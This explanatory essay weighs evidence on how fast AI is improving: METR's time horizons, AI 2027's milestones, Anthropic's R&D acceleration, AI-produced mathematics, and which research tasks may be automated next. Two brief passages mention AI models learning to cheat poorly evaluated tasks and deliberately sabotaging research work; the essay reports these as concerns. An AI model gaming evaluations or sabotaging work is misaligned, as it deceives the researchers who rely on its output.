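Errors in the human timings affect the horizons more than the trend. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about the timings, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger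 professionals. If it had, recent horizons would be too short compared with older ones, and the true growth would be faster.

Doubling the time horizon may also take more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A slightly better model can therefore go from a horizon of a few minutes to half an hour, which looks like three or four doublings. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so later models had to cross most of this range. Some of their apparent progress may come from the choice of tasks.

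The more serious objection is that METR's tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. The instructions are complete, nobody has to consult a colleague, and a program checks the result. METR agrees that this matters, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of a program. METR also bases a task's length on how long it would take a new hire or freelancer, not someone who already knows the project. The experts in its first speed trial had years of experience with their projects.

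Maintainers also reject a lot of code that passes its tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that they rejected half of the pull requests that passed SWE-bench's tests. Rejecting that much can greatly shorten a model's time horizon. Suppose maintainers rejected a third of GPT-5's passing solutions at every task length. GPT-5 would then need to pass the tests 75% of the time for half of its attempts to be acceptable, and its 50% horizon would fall from 137 minutes to about 36. If they rejected half, GPT-5 would have no 50% horizon, because fewer than half of its attempts would be acceptable even on very short tasks.

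The usual reply is that METR's time horizons can be too long even if the trend is right. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons started from different levels. If maintainers always rejected a third of the passing work and k stayed the same, horizons for acceptable code would double at the same rate as METR's.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this reply using data OpenAI and Google published on their models' performance on internal company work. He put the 80% horizons on this work at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's trend and Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's horizon on internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. If that is right, the gap between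 tests and real work is widening.

Naam addresses three possible replies: Epoch AI's index may not suit this comparison, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The last could matter a lot at an 80% threshold. If a quarter of the requests were made impossible, for example by a missing file, no model could reach 80% at any task length. Employees probably also give agents harder work as the agents improve. The comparison is strong evidence against reading METR's chart as a measure of ordinary work, but weaker evidence about how fast models are improving at that work.

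### The milestones in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI automating all coding and then accelerating its own development until it becomes superintelligent over the course of 2027. The scenario includes many specific milestones.

The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. According to a commenter in tdo's thread, the best score was about 64% when the scenario came out, and models reached only about 75%. That is roughly half the predicted rise. Another commenter there read the scenario's graph as showing an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Models passed three hours only in April 2026, so on that reading the forecast was at least several months too early.

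AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable quantities was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, if the scenario had a milestone arriving after ten months and it took 15, the pace would be 67%. Counting each prediction separately gives a higher figure, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the project prefers to average by category, which gives 58% to 66%. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

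Some later milestones are harder to score. One was that AI would be able to do everything taught in a computer science degree by late 2026. In March 2026, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave this a 48% chance (*Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*). Few people took part and they bet play money, so the figure is weak evidence of expert opinion. Models can probably pass most of the exams by now, but a degree also includes long group projects, and it is unclear from the milestone's wording whether those count.

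The AI Futures Project has since become less confident in using time horizons to predict when AI will automate coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows what time horizon that would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether doublings will keep getting faster, and the answer can shift the predicted date a lot. For these reasons, the project has begun to use revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up work.

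### Who expected too little and who expected too much

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction barely fits that range if it covers only Anthropic, where it came true about 18 months after he spoke, and it fails for code worldwide even with the extra year.

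Intelligibberish judged company leaders' predictions more harshly in March 2026, counting three clear failures, one that technically came true and one still open. It held the leaders to their original dates, which is fair when other people have to plan around them. Todd's more lenient rule is better for judging who understood the direction and approximate speed of progress. But his scoring relies heavily on benchmarks and revenue, and he chose which of his own forecasts to discuss.

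The table separates errors about capability, adoption and speed-up.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Most LEAP forecasters: 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Too low |
| Capability | *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by August 2025 | About 75% | Too high |
| Adoption | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Far less outside a few companies | Too high |
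| Adoption | Most LEAP forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too low |
| Revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too low |
| Revenue | *AI 2027*: $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too low |
| Speed-up | Experts in METR's first trial: tasks take nearly 40% less time | 19% more time | Too high |

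*AI 2027* overestimated agents' coding scores but underestimated how much customers would pay for imperfect agents. Revenue is only a rough guide to adoption, because it also rises when existing customers use more or pay higher prices.

Forecasts of speed-up are the hardest to score because few have dates and speed-up is poorly measured. The experts in METR's trial predicted results for 16 developers using early-2025 tools, so their mistake is weak evidence about forecasts for later agents. More recently, some forecasters have found that they expected too little speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that METR's November estimate of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research surprised them, and that it put this acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

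## 2026: coding agents enter research

The acceleration that surprised Lifland and colleagues happened at Anthropic, whose staff build coding agents and use them for much of their own work. Few social scientists used agents at the start of 2026, though most had tried a chatbot.

### Social scientists start more papers

In late February and March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,260 researchers who work with quantitative data. The company's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% of them had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week.

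Much of this research is already programming. An economist who wants to know whether a higher minimum wage reduced employment has to write code that loads payroll records, removes errors, fits a statistical model and draws charts. An agent can run that code, read an error message and try again, just as it does with software. Of the agent users, 97% used AI to write analysis code, while only a third of all AI users had ever used it to draft text.

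Use varied widely between fields. In economics, 39% of researchers used agents, compared with 25% in political science, 6% in public health and communication, and 4% in education. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them, more than twice the share among tenured professors. Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use agents as those with typically female names, and a gap remained when Anthropic compared people in the same field and at the same career stage.

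The true share among all social scientists was probably below 20%, because Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered free access to Claude, which would have attracted researchers curious about AI. However, the question covered only command-line agents, so it missed anyone who used agents only through a desktop app.

In the six months before the survey, agent users posted roughly 75% more working papers than others in the same field and at the same career stage, a difference of about half a paper. (A working paper is a draft that researchers share before a journal accepts it.) They also started about 10% more data projects and applied for more grants. But Anthropic found no sign that they submitted more new papers to journals or resubmitted revised ones faster.

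We can't tell from these differences what agents do for a researcher, because people chose whether to use one. Someone who writes a lot of papers and likes new tools would show up as a productive agent user even if the agent did nothing for her. Some of the extra papers were also probably well under way before the researchers started using agents. Discussion of Claude Code took off only in late December 2025, so a researcher who adopted it in January had used it for at most three of the six months in question.

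Journal papers take a long time to prepare, so March 2026 may have been too early to see more submissions. Or agents may help more with getting an analysis running than with the final revisions. That would match what Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub, where AI tools raised the amount of code far more than the number of releases.

A randomised experiment could settle part of this. Anthropic is running one that gives researchers access to Claude Code, but in May 2026 it said the experiment was ongoing and it had no results to report.

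The respondents expected AI to help them more than it would help their field. On a ten-point scale, 88% rated its effect on writing publishable papers above five, but 70% were less optimistic about its effect on social science as a whole. Journals depend on a limited number of referees, so a large increase in papers could slow review, as extra pull requests did at software companies.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

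In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude was doing more than writing code for other people's ideas, though people still supervised the work.

Anthropic's own models did the rating, and a model's rating of who led a project may differ from an engineer's. If Anthropic used the same method in both months, the increase is more reliable than the level, because any bias toward high ratings would have affected the February figure too. It isn't clear whether Anthropic would prefer to overstate or understate the share, since a high one would impress investors but also bring the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

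The share of work that Claude leads is also different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude's 26% took people no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The speed-up could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be lower if supervising Claude takes a lot of time, or if Claude mostly leads the less important projects.

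### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine whether its models were improving faster and, if so, how much of the speedup was due to AI. METR published its conclusions on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the estimate at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

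The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The blogger dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the recent trend on METR's graph as 29 points a year. If METR's ratio is right, the earlier trend was about 15 points a year, and Anthropic made almost two years of progress at that earlier rate in one year.

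| Estimate by METR | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement about Anthropic | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR gave two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is so much lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR's staff disagreed about how to read the evidence, according to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

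METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

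METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there. The 80% therefore doesn't mean that Claude was running the laboratory. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

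### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny. Readers can examine the benchmark trend, but they can't check METR's 80% figure because the reasons for it were redacted.

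METR disclosed some reasons to treat its conclusions with caution. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable.

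METR publicly criticised Anthropic, which is some evidence that METR is independent. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

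The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to it. The policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not work on its review and has not seen the redacted evidence.

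### Who was surprised and who disagrees

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) had expected roughly the acceleration METR found, and was surprised mainly by how many people were surprised by it. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast progress for months, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

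Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, was among those who changed their minds. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. He also thought the result ruled out the strongest versions of the argument that extra research labour is of little use without more computing power for experiments, but he considers it quite possible that a shortage of computing power will limit progress later.

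The most interesting objection is that Anthropic did speed up, but for another reason. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that a similar speedup had happened before. In mid-to-late 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast, almost entirely because of OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody attributed that speedup to coding agents, which were too weak at the time.

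Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024. Public data show them starting to rise faster about a year later, by a similar factor. Each company's rate of improvement has therefore roughly doubled once, and nostalgebraist asks why the second speedup should need a different explanation from the first. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

This fits METR's lower figure for all developers. OpenAI sped up in 2024, well before October 2025, so its faster pace counts towards the earlier rate in METR's comparison. It also fits METR's view that other factors helped at the start. But we would also expect the lower figure if Anthropic were ahead of other companies in using agents. METR had seen evidence about the causes that nostalgebraist had not, and still settled on 80%. Without that evidence, outsiders have good reason to believe Anthropic sped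 up but much less reason to be confident about why.

dprkay raised a smaller doubt by redrawing METR's graph. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its earlier Opus models. A single jump in scores from a larger model can make a trend line steeper even if research goes no faster afterwards. METR's data rule out a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace fits them well. According to Mowshowitz, the case for a lasting change depends on scores from Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been a jump at Mythos and nothing more.

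### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace at which models improve, it must have far more than doubled the speed of researchers' work, because that work is only one of several inputs to progress. Cotra estimates the researchers' speedup in three steps.

1. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same power. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, research methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. Cotra's own range is two to three times.
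2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which progress is labour^½ × computing power^½. With the same power for experiments, doubling or tripling the pace takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and faster progress uses them up sooner. More and more labour is then needed just to keep up the new pace, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten.

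Cotra means that each researcher gets as much done in a day as they used to in ten days. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which she finds surprisingly close to her result.

The match is less impressive than it looks. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time, although it had slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. Cotra's figure is also very sensitive to the starting point. Replacing the doubling with METR's 1.4 for all developers lowers the nine in step two to about three.

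METR (2026) had addressed the same question in July, starting instead from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merged per day. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a speed-up of 8^½, or about 2.8, from coding agents alone. Any help with reading, planning or interpreting results would add to that.

This assumes that each new line is worth as much as an old one, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If useful code only tripled, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.7. The formula also fits poorly with data on the GitHub developers studied by Demirer and colleagues. Their 17-fold increase in code should have led to about four times as many releases, but releases rose by 30%. Research may have fewer steps that require waiting for other people than publishing software does,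 which is a reason to measure its speed-up directly.

### One task and two models

Measuring directly how much AI helps had become difficult. In METR's second speed trial, some developers refused to take part and others held back tasks because they did not want to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot that avoids both problems. It gives everyone AI and the same task, and randomly assigns only the model each person works with.

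The task was to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new examples, so this is a small piece of real AI research engineering, and it can be scored by timing the script. Participants had eight hours of active working time, excluding time when only the agent was working. Some used Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and others used Claude Fable 5, released in June.

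People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours. That is a speed-up factor of 1.8, a large difference for two models released four months apart. The pilot measured only the gain from using the newer model, not the total gain from AI, because nobody in it worked unaided. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast as they would be unaided, for example, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast.

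The result also depends on the endpoint METR chose. Speeding up a script usually gets harder as the obvious improvements run out. If the Opus 4.6 group made most of its progress in the first five hours and then improved slowly, an endpoint at five hours could have given a smaller factor. A single task with a clear score also can't represent research in which the hard part is deciding what to try. METR published the pilot as a research note, which goes through less review than its full reports. The pilot is mainly useful as a design that METR can repeat with each new model and with other tasks.

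### Discoveries that outsiders can count

Another approach is to count discoveries instead of studying how researchers work. In August 2026, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries around January 2026, when the effects of AI might first become visible. It counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI, so it didn't rely on AI companies' announcements. A faster rate could still have other causes.

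The results, which Human Progress reproduced, differed by field. People were finding security flaws in software much faster than before. New results in mathematics were coming somewhat faster, though METR found these harder to measure objectively. The pace of optimisations, such as rewriting an algorithm so that it needs fewer steps, had not changed dramatically.

The last result is surprising given METR's pilot, in which a newer model made people much faster at this sort of work. The difference may be because speeding up one script is far easier than beating the best published method. AI companies may also be keeping their best optimisations secret, since these save them money and help them compete.

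### Mathematics and machine-checked proof

The count of mathematical results was soon out of date. At the end of July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI had solved three problems from a list of 50 that had resisted serious attempts by professional mathematicians.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, with hardly any human guidance.

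That many papers would overwhelm the usual process, in which other mathematicians read each proof line by line. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which is easy to make and tedious to find. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers, or some 325, came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

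Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A person or a model writes out the argument in enough detail for a program to confirm that every step follows from the ones before. A checked proof gives a stronger guarantee than software tests because it covers every case the theorem describes, while tests only try a program on a few chosen inputs. When a step fails, Lean returns an error message that a model can use to repair the proof, just as a coding agent responds to a failed test.

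People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted. Suppose a mathematician asks whether an equation has infinitely many solutions in whole numbers, but the Lean version accidentally allows fractions. Lean would accept a correct proof of the easier claim. Checking for this means reading the statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

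Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the proof was ready on 18 October, a Lean version followed the next day, and the company published both on 26 October. Because the Lean version had already settled that the proof was correct, other mathematicians could start on understanding the argument and using it. Someone still needs to check the roughly 400 October manuscripts without Lean code for mistakes.

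## Estimating how soon other research tasks will be automated

In programming, and in mathematics written in Lean, a computer can check an answer within seconds. Many researchers think this is the main reason AI advanced so fast in both, and they use it to predict the order in which research tasks will be automated. The evidence from coding gives some support to that order, but much less to any particular date.

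### Why software came first

The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a strong version of this argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve, for example, but anyone can quickly check a finished one. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help:

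1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions from better to worse.

Karpathy has made nearly the same argument, saying that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh after each attempt, make a great many attempts and get an automatic score for each.

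As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that it would be difficult for a hard-to-check benchmark to become popular. We would therefore see a long list of solved, easily checked benchmarks even if AI were just as good at tasks that are hard to check.

Comparing fields is a better test, because software had at least four other advantages. There was a huge amount of public code to train on, the work was already done on a computer, programmers could undo most mistakes, and the people building agents were programmers who used them every day.

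Philosophy has plenty of public text, can be done on a computer and rarely causes irreversible damage, but no program can tell whether a philosophical argument is good. When METR had models score such arguments, the models did worse than people. This fits Wei's law, but it could also be because AI companies have had less reason to train models on philosophy.

In mathematics, proofs can be checked very reliably, but there are far fewer public proofs in Lean than programs on GitHub. Models still solved famous problems in 2026, so a large stock of examples may matter less once a model can produce its own attempts and learn from the ones that pass. Most mathematicians don't build AI systems either, so AI can evidently advance in a field whose researchers don't build the tools themselves, as long as an AI company takes an interest in the field.

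Working on a computer doesn't by itself make a task quick to automate. Economists and education researchers both work on computers, but in Anthropic's survey the economists were about ten times as likely to use coding agents. The risk of irreversible mistakes also slows adoption. Within software, far fewer developers use AI on live systems than use it to write code.

Wei's example from software shows a limit of his argument. He writes that any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can check that the photos load, but this doesn't show that users' data is safe. The makers of the Lovable apps that exposed personal data could also see their apps working. When people call a task easy to check, they often mean that one aspect of it is easy to check, and AI may improve at that aspect much faster than at the rest.

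People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. Lean has similarly made research mathematics easier to check. But preparation doesn't make every task quick to check. Wei writes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

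### Which research tasks might come next

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their own work. They agreed that automation over the next five years would concentrate on carrying out experiments, through coding and debugging, and not on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Owen sorted their tasks as follows:

| Easier to automate | Unclear | Harder to automate |
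|---|---|---|
| Writing prototype code | Planning an experiment in detail | Choosing research directions |
| Finding and fixing errors | Making systems more efficient | Interpreting results |
| Watching over training runs | Organising training across many machines | |

Debugging ranked as easier to automate partly because fixes are easy to check, so even an unreliable tool is useful. Choosing research directions takes little of a researcher's time, but much of a project's success depends on it.

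The interviewees disagreed about how quickly automation would come. Two expected that within five years agents would implement whole experiments from a description, which could automate half or more of their work. Another considered a productivity gain of 20% to 50% extremely optimistic. Two years later, something close to the optimists' forecast had happened at Anthropic. The predicted order of tasks has held up better than most of the dates, although efficiency work may belong earlier, since people in METR's November pilot took much less time to speed up a training script with a newer model.

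The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three categories by the quality of its feedback. He is mainly concerned with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, but the categories apply more widely. In "number-go-up" research, progress means improving a score, such as a program's running time. In "normal science", experiments show whether an idea works, though somebody has to design and interpret them. In conceptual research, people can do little more than think about whether an argument is right. Carlsmith expects evaluation to be easiest in the first category and hardest in the last.

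Carlsmith says good evaluation helps in two ways. A company can train a model directly on the score, and even without such training, people can try different methods and keep what works. Without good evaluation, a model may learn to cheat, or people may not know how to judge its work.

Carlsmith also points out that we rarely judge research on its content alone. We trust a textbook partly because we know something about the professors who wrote it. We know less about how far to trust an AI system, so we need to be better at judging the work itself. An AI could therefore write as well as an expert and still be harder to use than the expert. Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to test ways of evaluating other kinds of research.

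Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research draws a different distinction, between pipeline automation and research automation. In pipeline automation, people design a process and AI carries it out. Research automation covers the research process itself, including coming up with ideas. An economist might work out how to clean one country's payroll records and then have an agent do the same for 50 more. This would save her months of work but wouldn't automate economics. Most fields contain both kinds of work, so asking when AI will automate "biology" or "economics" is probably too broad a question.

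A scoring exercise on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, combines seven factors:

- how long the tasks are
- how much they depend on insight instead of engineering
- how much training data exists
- how clear the feedback is
- whether computing power or labour holds the work back
- whether a model might deliberately sabotage the work
- how much companies want to automate it

The exercise rates ten areas of AI research from 1 to 10 on each factor, where higher means easier to speed up, and takes a weighted average. The ratings combine the judgements of one person and three chatbots. The table shows five of the areas and the two most heavily weighted factors.

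| Area | Clear feedback | Little need for computing power | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds for agents | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Efficient training and use of models | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Better methods for initial training | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Alignment theory | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

On average, research that makes AI more capable scores 6.45 and research that makes it safer scores 5.21. If this is right, AI will speed up its own improvement before it speeds up the work of keeping it safe. But the result depends heavily on the weights. Safety research needs less computing power, and doubling the weight given to computing needs shrinks the gap from 1.24 to about 0.14. The scores are a good reason to expect scaffold research to be automated before alignment theory, but only a weak one to expect all capabilities research to be automated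 before all safety research.

More detailed lists of tasks may help with these estimates. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result. This level matches Anthropic's description of the work that Claude leads. Epoch AI proposed the list because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure.

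Even a complete list of research tasks could mislead, because future systems might not need some of them, such as writing memos for colleagues, and might make progress in an entirely different way. Earlier attempts to predict automation from the features of tasks also have a poor record. Owen estimates that they explained perhaps 1% to 10% of the changes in hiring and wages across the whole economy.

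### Three research tasks compared

The table covers three research tasks: analysing a data set, running a laboratory experiment and framing a new research question. It gives each task a rough score from 0 to 2 for each of the five advantages that software had, and includes fixing a software bug for comparison.

| Advantage | Software bug | Data analysis | Laboratory experiment | New question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
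| Cheap checking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Many public examples | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Work already on a computer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reversible mistakes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Toolmakers do it themselves | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 2 | 6 |

Data analysis comes closest to software, and many economists already use agents for it. It loses a point because an analysis can run without errors and still be wrong. Suppose an agent studying the minimum wage removes everyone with no recorded wage. That drops the people who lost their jobs, so the agent finds no job losses. The economist can catch this by making up payroll records in which exactly 5% of workers lose their jobs and checking whether the agent's code reports 5%. That takes some preparation, but she can reuse the test every time the agent changes the code.

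A laboratory experiment produces a fairly objective result. If a chemist tests whether a compound kills a certain bacterium, the bacteria will either grow or not. But they need time to grow, a contaminated sample is lost, and a person or machine has to handle the dishes. Wei thinks progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because people can try things out more quickly. An agent can still choose the compounds, write the instructions and analyse the measurements, so we should expect those parts to change years before the experiment as a whole.

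The total score for framing a new question is misleading because it lets strengths in some areas offset a weakness that may matter more than all of them. It may take years of work to find out whether a question was worth asking, and experts often disagree even then. OpenAI's mathematical results are little evidence of how well AI can frame new questions, because people had already posed the problems.

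Anthropic gathered some direct evidence by testing whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. However, agreeing with a researcher doesn't show that Claude's choice was right, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than coming up with the project.

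In ordinary use, people still did most of this work in early 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. That division could reflect Claude's limits or just people's preference for deciding what to do themselves. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better.

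### How slow steps limit the whole

Suppose AI makes some of a researcher's work much faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Computer scientists have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

Here c is the share of the original time spent on the affected work, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. If a project takes ten days, including four days of coding, and coding becomes ten times as fast, the four days shrink to 0.4. The other six days remain, so the project takes 6.4 days and is about 1.56 times as fast.

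| Share of work affected | Overall speed-up if it becomes 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 20 |

If coding takes 40% of a project's time, even perfect coding agents can't make the project more than 1.67 times as fast. Improving those agents soon stops helping, and further gains have to come from automating other steps. This is one reason the order in which AI takes on tasks matters so much.

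The formula assumes that the remaining work stays the same, but agents can add to it, as they have at software companies, where code reviews have piled up. Suppose one of the six remaining days was for review, and checking the agent's code now takes three days. The project then takes 8.4 days and is only 1.19 times as fast. The formula can also underestimate the speedup. A researcher who can get code written quickly might replace a slow experiment with a simulation, or drop a doubtful idea after a quick prototype, and so save time on steps the agent didn't perform.

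In AI research, the main step that more labour can't speed up is waiting for experiments to run. A company owns a limited number of chips, so it can't run ten times as many experiments just because it has ten times as many ideas. Researchers can choose experiments more carefully or design them to use less compute, but nobody knows how much this can help.

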